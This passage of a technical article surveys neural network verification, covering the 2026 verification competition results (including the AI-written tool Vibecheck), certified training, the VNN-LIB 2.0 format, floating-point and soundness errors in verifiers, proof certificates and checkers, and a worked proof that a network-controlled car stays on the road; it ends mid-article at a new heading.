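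Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Together, the benchmarks had 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Score | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
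| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
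| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

The winner settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, which an AI system wrote, came close behind.

SuperSimple is the most informative entry for judging how hard the competition is. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, submitted it as a minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops there without splitting the problem into subproblems. It settled 46% of the instances, finding 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Finding faults in these networks is therefore mostly easy, and the more sophisticated methods are useful mainly for proving the properties that hold.

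The 46% also overstates the baseline's performance, because one sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, supplies almost a third of all instances. The winner settled all 1,080 safeNLP instances and SuperSimple settled 823. Without safeNLP, the winner's share is 91% and the baseline's is 32%.

Teams tune their tools for known benchmarks, so competition results do not show how well the tools would work for an ordinary user. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each and allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and sixteen years of CPU time.

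König found that the verifiers had different strengths. On 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, five tools without GPUs settled 1,913 between them, but all five settled only 42 of the same questions. The three GPU tools settled 2,308 between them, and all three settled 948 of the same questions. A user could therefore prove much more with several tools than with only the best one. The 2026 field looks less balanced, since α,β-CROWN had or shared the top score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, but most of the verifiers König tested did not compete that year.

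### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters (weights and constants) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table below gives the winner's results on eight benchmarks. A varying input is one that the specification allows to change.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
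| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generator with a checker | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

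A network's size doesn't show how much a tool has proved about it. The image classifier VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 specifications allow only one pixel to change. A proof of one of these specifications doesn't cover images in which a different pixel changes, or in which two pixels change.

Verification difficulty depends much more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of weights. If the inputs to the earlier small network are narrowed so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, both sums lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Both ReLUs are then active throughout, so y is exactly 2x₁ and the limit of 1.4 can be verified without splitting. A one-pixel change also gives a small input set, so it can leave most of VGG16's neurons decided.

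It is also possible to make a network harder without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is active and simply returns z. But z also equals

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

and both of these ReLUs are undecided. The benchmark generator Relusplitter makes life difficult for verifiers by turning decided neurons into undecided ones in an equivalent network. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances in that benchmark, some of which use the original networks. SuperSimple settled 52.

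When only a few inputs vary, a verifier can also split the input ranges into small boxes, and the bounds in each box soon become tight. This helps explain why lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters are manageable. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so the verifier has to split on neurons.

Vision transformers are image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others. Those in the benchmark have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. They are hard to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input and use smooth functions such as softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A tool can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it at zero, but some error always remains when it approximates these products and curves with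 linear pieces, however finely it divides them.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result doesn't show much because a mistaken proof was unlikely to be exposed. The benchmark's creators had removed images for which they could find a counterexample.

Proof attempts failed for a different reason on the traffic-sign networks. Their neurons return only −1 or +1, so an undecided neuron jumps from one value to the other. No tool proved any property of these networks, and the winner's 36 results are all counterexamples.

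α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved in the whole regular track, and 200 of them concern image classification. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that basic bounds could settle, so their results measure how the tools perform on difficult instances rather than on typical images.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Normal training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training images. Adversarial training searches for a change to each image that raises the loss, then reduces the loss on the changed image, but a stronger search may still find a worse change. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss that holds for every allowed change.

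The basic version, interval bound propagation, pushes the box of allowed images through the network with the same crude intervals that gave y ≤ 4 above. From the result it computes how far the correct class is guaranteed to lead each of the others, and from those margins an upper limit on the loss, L_bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the quantity that training then minimises as

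κ · L_image + (1 − κ) · L_bound

where L_image is the loss on the unchanged image. Training starts with κ = 1 and tiny perturbations, then lowers κ and enlarges the perturbations step by step. Without this gradual start the training is unstable.

Interval bounds are loose, but the best current methods all train with them. Two recent methods reduce the effect of this looseness. SABR propagates a smaller box around an adversarial input, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial training loss. SABR's loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this is harmless because a verifier checks the trained network.

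Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and a perturbation of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two steps out of 255.

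| Images and perturbation | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

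Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The timeouts also leave it unclear whether the wide or the normal network is more robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide network appears less robust, but if every timed-out property held, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the normal network.

The biggest drawback of certified training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. Conventionally trained networks readily classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, the certified networks classify 57% correctly and provide a guarantee for about 35% of images. For most applications, it's hard to see how protection against tiny changes would be worth so many additional mistakes on unchanged images.

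Progress at this larger perturbation has nearly stopped. With proper tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, the old interval method reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, which is several years newer, reached 54.18% and 35.27%. Smaller perturbations leave more room for improvement. On TinyImageNet, better tuning alone raised SABR from 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy to 40.61% and 28.86%.

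Even these numbers are optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so they could compare their results with earlier ones, but they call the practice clearly problematic. When they used separate images to choose settings for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

Tuning also takes a lot of computation. The search ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, and the final check of the SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the check to 227 hours and didn't change which networks were chosen as best. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than keep raising time limits to get a few more proofs.

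### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0, the older version of the specification format, suits properties such as local robustness. It assumes a single network with one input list and one output list, which makes many other properties awkward to express.

One of these is monotonicity. In the small network above, raising x₁ while x₂ stays the same should never lower y. A counterexample to this consists of two inputs, so the specification has to mention the network twice. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line that gives the version, the query looks like this:

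```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line specifies that f and g are the same network, and the last line describes the forbidden outcome, a drop in y. Neither ReLU's output decreases as x₁ increases, so no counterexample exists.

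Users of version 1.0 had to merge two copies of a network into one larger file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a file that nobody deploys, and that it can't reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Some benchmarks used similar workarounds. LinearizeNN compares a network's output with a formula in the network's inputs, so it added connections that carry the inputs through to the output. A power-grid benchmark built the equations for electrical constraints into the network because the format has no sines or cosines.

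Version 2.0 also allows several inputs and outputs of different kinds, such as an image and data about the camera. A query can refer to values inside the network. An `isomorphic-to` line declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights, as happens after retraining. Version 2.0 has an exact grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, which Roy and colleagues formalised in the theorem prover Agda. Version 1.0 had neither, and different tools accepted incompatible variants of it.

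That vagueness may explain a disagreement about the old format. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions offer the same arithmetic operations.

All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions, and four benchmarks outside the regular track came only in the new version. One of those four checks monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks. Four of the five tools with results for it found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored on another of the four, which combines several kinds of input.

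The word `real` in the query above concerns rounding. In version 1.0, users could not specify whether they wanted a proof about exact or rounded arithmetic. In version 2.0, they can write `float32` to ask about the rounded arithmetic of a common 32-bit format, or `real` to let the tool ignore rounding, despite the risk.

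## Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can report that a property holds when it doesn't, because of a bug or rounding errors in its own calculations. Even a correct proof over the real numbers may not apply to the deployed network, which rounds at every step.

### True over the real numbers, false on the computer

The common 32-bit floating-point format stores about seven significant decimal digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, it can hold only even numbers. When an exact result lies midway between two neighbouring ones, the standard rule is to round to the one whose last stored binary digit is 0.

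That is enough to break a simple property of SoftSign, an activation function:

softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

Over the real numbers, the output never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives SoftSign as a case where this fails in 32-bit arithmetic, and two neighbouring inputs are enough to see why:

| x | Exact 1 + x | Stored 1 + x | Output |
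|---|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 | 16,777,217 | 16,777,216 | 1 |
| 16,777,218 | 16,777,219 | 16,777,220 | 0.99999988 |

When the machine computed SoftSign, the output fell as the input rose. A correct proof that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not guarantee that its computed output never decreases.

The order of operations also affects the result. Adding 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 from left to right gives 0 in this format, but adding the last two first gives 1. Software libraries and processors add in different orders, so the same network file can give different outputs on two machines. An attacker could use such a sum to turn on bad behaviour only in deployment, where it equals 0, because a verifier using exact arithmetic would compute 1.

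In a network with moderate weights, rounding can invalidate a proof only if the proved bound is very close to the limit. Rounding in one 32-bit operation changes the result by at most about one part in 17 million. The approximate-maximum network described at the start had a proved worst error of 0.0624 against a limit of 0.1, and rounding adds far less than 0.0001 to that error. Rounding is a greater risk for image classifiers because two classes have almost equal scores somewhere in the input space, and an attacker can search for that place.

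Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, systematically studied how floating-point error leads verifiers to wrong answers. They searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. They also constructed networks whose design and weights caused an incomplete verifier to produce wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model every floating-point calculation accurately or conservatively, including both the network's calculations and its own.

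A conservative verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, then adds an allowance for the network's own rounding. This makes verification slower and less precise, and few developers advertise it. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction in their 2025 competition entry. In 2026 the developers limited the claim to CPUs but chose a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not cover all their results from that year.

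Another approach is to verify the code that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* treats a network as a C program and checks it with general software verifiers. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 the size of VGG16. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses floating-point execution, but for guarantees that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

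### Tests with known answers

Bugs are harder to study than rounding, because on most benchmarks nobody knows which properties are true. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, one of the competition's organisers, built the benchmark SAT ReLU to avoid this problem. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each, and encoded them as networks much as the hardness proof for *Reluplex* did. Because the correct answers are known, a verifier that claims to have proved the property for a satisfiable formula must be wrong.

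In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. But the false properties in this set were easy to refute. Eight tools found counterexamples to all 50, and SobolBox, which only samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs, found counterexamples to 49. If a tool finds a counterexample in its opening search, it doesn't have to attempt a proof, so the property doesn't test its proof code.

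Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks that have counterexamples which the usual attacks tend to miss. A hand-made network gives the idea. For x between 0 and 1, take

y = max(0, 1 − 1000 · |x − 0.37|)

and the claim that y never exceeds 0.5. The claim is false, since y = 1 at x = 0.37. But y is flat at zero outside an interval 0.002 wide, so a search that follows gradients gets no hint of where to go, and a hundred random starting points all miss the interval about 82% of the time. A verifier with a bug in its bounds might well report a proof here. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in leading verifiers with their trained networks.

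The 2026 competition used a new version of the benchmark, with two networks and 60 properties. The gradient search in the baseline tool SuperSimple found no counterexamples, so hiding them worked. Five tools each proved 14 properties, which suggests that the other 46 are false. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, refuted 45 and gave one incorrect answer, its only one in the regular track. Vibecheck refuted 39 and gave no incorrect answers.

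### Incorrect results in 2026

Ladner and colleagues give a count of incorrect results for each tool, and their results for single benchmarks show where these arose:

| Tool | Incorrect | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, 294 on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
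| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted handwritten digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generator with a checker |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as unsound proofs. A tool that correctly reports a violation but fails to support it with a valid counterexample has not claimed to prove a false property. The clearest case is Agate, whose only developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results are consistent with his account. On safeNLP, the leading tools refuted 662 properties and Agate had 661 incorrect results. On ACAS Xu, they refuted 47 and Agate had 46 incorrect results. Agate probably found nearly all of these counterexamples but wrote them out incorrectly.

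The bug can't explain all of Agate's wrong answers, though. On the power-grid benchmark, Agate had 15 incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties. If those proofs are right, at most seven properties are false, so at least eight of Agate's wrong answers had some other cause.

### Counterexamples just over the line

The organisers also changed how they check a counterexample. In earlier years, they accepted one that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, to allow for rounding, so two contradictory answers could both be correct.

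For example, the small network used earlier for bound propagation has an output y of at most 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, and a verifier can prove this. Suppose another tool submits the input (1.000001, 0), for which y = 2.000002, as a counterexample. Its first coordinate is outside the permitted range by a millionth. Under a rule that tolerates this, the counterexample is valid even though the proof is too, because the tolerance in effect allows a slightly larger input range than the one the proof covers.

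Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in one fixed software environment and check the output:

- If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can convict a tool that reported a proof.
- If the output meets the counterexample's conditions only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against anyone else's proof.

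Two tools can therefore both earn points for opposite answers, and this seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark outside the regular track. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and refuted the other 16. Vibecheck refuted 17, so at least one property must have a proof from α,β-CROWN and a counterexample from Vibecheck, yet neither tool received a penalty. A counterexample that passed only because of the tolerance would explain this.

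### Vibecheck and the value of a clean record

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. It combines most of the known methods, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It scored less than 3% below the winner, a tool many researchers have developed over years, and had or tied for the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. The group's older tool, nnenum, entered about half as many benchmarks and scored about a fifth as much.

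Whether anyone should rely on Vibecheck's proofs is a separate matter, and its lack of incorrect results settles less than it seems to.

The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reports a property as proved when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it twice. It had a perfect score on two benchmarks, and on the image generator it was credited with nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

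According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou reported 100% success on the vision-transformer benchmark in 2023, but its results there later proved unsound. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 therefore warrant caution. As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the computed bounds. This check takes little compute, but it can miss errors.

Vibecheck's record is better evidence than SobolBox's, because Vibecheck's method is meant to be sound and α,β-CROWN reached the same verdict on most properties. However, there is little direct evidence about its proof code. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN refuted 21 more properties than Vibecheck, so there were at least 21 false properties that Vibecheck could not refute, and it correctly did not claim to have proved them. It found counterexamples to nearly all the other false properties, perhaps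 before it attempted any proof. The benchmarks were also public during development, and Bak, one of the organisers, had co-proposed three of them. The results would not reveal a bug that appears only with kinds of layer or specification absent from the benchmarks.

### Proof certificates

A verifier can avoid asking for trust by writing down its reasoning for another program to check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou. Their example is a chain of two ReLUs:

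b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = max(0, b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = max(0, b₂), y = f₂

With x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, can y lie between 0.25 and 0.5? It can't, because b₂ is never positive. The certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, with a contradiction at the end of each branch:

| Case | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive, so b₁ ≤ 0 | b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
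| First active, second inactive, so f₂ = 0 | f₂ = y is at least 0.25 |
| Both active, so f₁ = b₁ and b₂ ≥ 0 | b₂ is at most −2 |

The last contradiction takes several equations. For such cases the certificate stores one number, a multiplier, for each equation:

−2 · (x₁ − x₂ − b₁) = 0

1 · (−b₂ − 2f₁) = 0

−2 · (b₁ − f₁) = 0

When the checker adds these up, b₁ and f₁ cancel, which leaves b₂ = 2x₂ − 2x₁. So b₂ is at most 2 · 1 − 2 · 2 = −2, which contradicts the requirement that b₂ ≥ 0 for an active ReLU. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but the checker can check them using only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

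Because the checker doesn't search, it can use exact fractions, which were too slow for *Reluplex*. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a contradiction grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction over d variables needs at most d + 1 constraints, however many the network produces.

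On the ACAS Xu networks, writing certificates slowed Marabou by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. Isac and colleagues covered only piecewise linear activation functions and left smooth ones for future work.

Certificate size is a bigger problem, because each split adds a branch to the proof tree and a certificate can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final contradiction doesn't need, which made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%. Marabou has to switch off some of its optimisations when it writes certificates, so the 5.7% figure understates the overhead compared with the fastest verifiers.

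Certificates should also work for bound propagation. α,β-CROWN's bounds hold for every permitted choice of slopes and multipliers, so if the tool recorded its splits and the slopes and multipliers it chose in each case, a checker could recompute every bound once, with careful rounding. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have published work with Matthew Dwyer on generating and checking proofs for neural networks. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but it did not require them in 2026.

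### Checking the checker

Marabou's own proof checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues favour verifying the checker rather than the verifier, because the checker is far smaller and changes less often. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues did this in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024). Imandra is a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma, in the same system. Their work could also let interactive theorem provers accept results from neural network verifiers, as many already do from logic solvers.

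Greater reliability also makes the proof checker slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version that let users choose faster data structures that had not been proved correct, or accept parts of a certificate unchecked.

Experience with general logic solvers suggests that this care is necessary. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used z3. He had AI agents write new checkers with machine-checked proofs of their correctness. People reviewed only the specifications, and separate agents wrote two checkers for most certificate formats. This approach would also suit a tool like Vibecheck, because nobody would need to read the AI's code to trust a result.

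Philipp's tests also found gaps that a correctness proof can leave. One checker still passed verification after its exit commands were deliberately swapped, even though it then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. In another case, a defective solver produced valid proofs of a different problem from the one it had received. A checker for neural networks could miss the same kind of error if it relied on the verifier's translation of the problem, so it needs to read the network and the specification from the original files.

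## A car that must stay on the road: joining a network proof to a program proof

Daggitt and colleagues show how to join a network proof to a program proof, using the example of a neural network that steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. Boyer, Green and Moore posed the problem in 1990 with an ordinary program as the controller. The problem is small enough to work through by hand.

### The car and the wind

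The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it while its position p, measured from the centre line, lies between −3 and 3. Time advances in steps. In each step the wind speed w shifts by at most 1, the car moves sideways, a sensor gives a reading r that is wrong by at most 0.25, and the controller c changes the car's sideways velocity v. With primes marking the new values:

w′ = w + shift

p′ = p + v + w′

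r′ = p′ + error

v′ = v + c(r′, r)

The controller receives only the current and the previous reading, not the wind speed or the true position. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, whatever the permitted shifts and errors and however long the journey lasts.

### Three lemmas

Networks perform best on inputs of a standard size, so a function e rescales each reading x, in metres, to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network f. This turns the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1. A function u converts the network's output into a change of velocity; in this example, it leaves the number unchanged. The controller is the combination u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u.

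Here s(h) is the whole system with h as its controller, and Ψ is the claim that the car stays on the road. The proof also uses the property Φ, which describes a good controller in metres, and the property Ξ, which describes a good network in rescaled numbers.

| Lemma | In words | In symbols | Who or what proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The car stays on the road with any controller that has Φ | ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)) | A person, in the theorem prover Agda |
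| Conversion | Any network that has Ξ gives a controller that has Φ | ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | Vehicle, the team's own tool |
| Network | This network has Ξ | Ξ(f) | Marabou, the successor to Reluplex |

Together the lemmas imply Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), the claim about the real controller. Only the program lemma involves the wind. If engineers retrain the network, they need a new proof of only the network lemma, because no other part of the proof involves the weights.

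For the car, Φ is the condition that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

|c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| < 1.25

The expression 2r′ − r equals r′ + (r′ − r), which is roughly the car's position after the next step if it keeps drifting as it did in the last one. Φ requires the controller's correction to bring that predicted position within 1.25 metres of the centre line.

### Why such a controller keeps the car on the road

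The Agda proof is an induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors. A reader can work through it by hand by tracking p + v + w, the car's next position if the wind doesn't change. Suppose that at some moment this quantity lies strictly between −2 and 2.

The new position p′ is p + v + w plus a wind shift of at most 1, so it lies between −3 and 3 and the car is still on the road. The new reading is then within 3.25 of the centre, as the previous one was, and Φ applies. Since p′ = p + v + w′, the sum v + w′ equals p′ − p, and so

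p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + c(r′, r)

The right-hand side contains true positions where Φ has readings. Replacing the readings with true positions changes the value by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The absolute value of the new quantity is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, which is the condition the argument started from. If the car starts in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways velocity, the quantity starts at 0 and the condition always holds.

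The figure 1.25 also comes from this argument. It is half the road's width, minus the largest wind shift, minus three times the largest sensor error. If the sensor could be wrong by half a metre, the controller's tolerance would be only 0.5.

A proof by induction covers journeys of any length. Fully automatic tools, which compute the states a system can reach, rarely handle more than a few hundred steps, according to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026).

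The proof is only as realistic as its model, though, and the model doesn't limit the wind speed or the car's sideways velocity. If the wind speed grew by 1 at every step for a thousand steps, it would reach 1,000 metres per step, and the theorem would still hold because the car would be steering against the wind at almost the same speed.

### The embedding gap

The conversion lemma is easy to prove for the car because e only shifts and scales two numbers. For most systems it is the hard part, and neither kind of prover can close this embedding gap alone.

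Automatic verifiers reason about lists of real numbers and the operations inside a network, but e and u can contain any computation, and the quantities people care about are often discrete, such as the position of a switch. An interactive theorem prover can express all of this, but someone would have to write out Ξ in the prover and reason about it. Ξ may involve tens of thousands of network inputs, none of which means anything to a reader.

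Cordeiro and colleagues show that even yes-or-no inputs complicate verification. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", an exact query must require that x = 0 or x = 1. Each such "or" makes verification take much more computation, and twenty of these inputs allow about a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to require 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof over this larger set is still valid, but the verifier may instead return a counterexample at x = 0.97, which no user can enter.

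For the car, anyone can derive Ξ with school algebra. Let x₀ and x₁ be the rescaled current and previous readings, and y the network's output. Undoing the rescaling gives r′ = 8x₀ − 4 and r = 8x₁ − 4. Readings between −3.25 and 3.25 become inputs between 0.75/8 = 0.09375 and 7.25/8 = 0.90625. The expression in Φ becomes

y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4

A counterexample makes this at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. A verifier takes the two possibilities as separate queries, each with the same limits on x₀ and x₁:

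16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75

−16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25

These are the queries that Daggitt and colleagues print. If neither has a solution, the network has Ξ.

The algebra guards against mistakes such as typing Φ into the verifier without the rescaling, which would make the condition |y + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25. A network that computes y = x₁ − 2x₀ satisfies this condition exactly. But when the car is 2 metres from the centre and was 1 metre away before, the network's inputs are 0.75 and 0.625 and it returns −0.875, while Φ requires an output between −4.25 and −1.75. The car would be heading for a point 2.125 metres from the centre, and the next wind shift could push it off the road.

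Such slips are a real danger because engineers usually write the specification three times: for training, for the verifier and for the theorem prover. They have only their own judgement to ensure that the three versions agree.

### One specification, three translations

Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler that produces all three versions from one text. Slightly shortened and without its declarations, the car's specification reads:

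```
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0
          + 2 * x ! 0 - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

Here `x ! 0` is the current reading and `x ! 1` the previous one. All the limits are in metres, so an engineer who knows about roads but not machine learning can check them. The language records the size of every list of numbers in the list's type, so the compiler rejects a specification that refers to a third reading when there are only two.

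For the verifier, Vehicle carries out the algebra above automatically. It solves the equations for the quantities in metres and substitutes the results, then combines inequalities to eliminate any that remain. It then runs Marabou on each query. If Marabou finds a counterexample such as (0.75, 0.625), Vehicle converts it back to metres and reports readings of 2 and 1.

Vehicle writes a file for the theorem prover Agda that declares the network as an unknown function, without its weights, and states that it has the property `safe`. Agda rechecks a proof several times a minute while someone works on it, so running Marabou each time would be too slow. Vehicle instead stores Marabou's result with a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Vehicle has verified the new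 network.

### What the finished proof still trusts

A matching hash shows only that the network file is the one Marabou examined. Agda accepts Marabou's verdict without checking it. A proof certificate could remove the need to trust that verdict, and both Vehicle papers list this as future work.

The proof also relies on Vehicle's translation of the specification. Vehicle's developers had proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the verifier are correct, but they had not proved this for the export to theorem provers. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues added a written argument that the export preserves a specification's meaning. The argument assumes that the type-checker and two other parts of the compiler work correctly.

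Finally, Vehicle treats all arithmetic as exact. For the car, verifying the network with a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25 would leave ample room for rounding errors.

### Other provers and a drug dispenser

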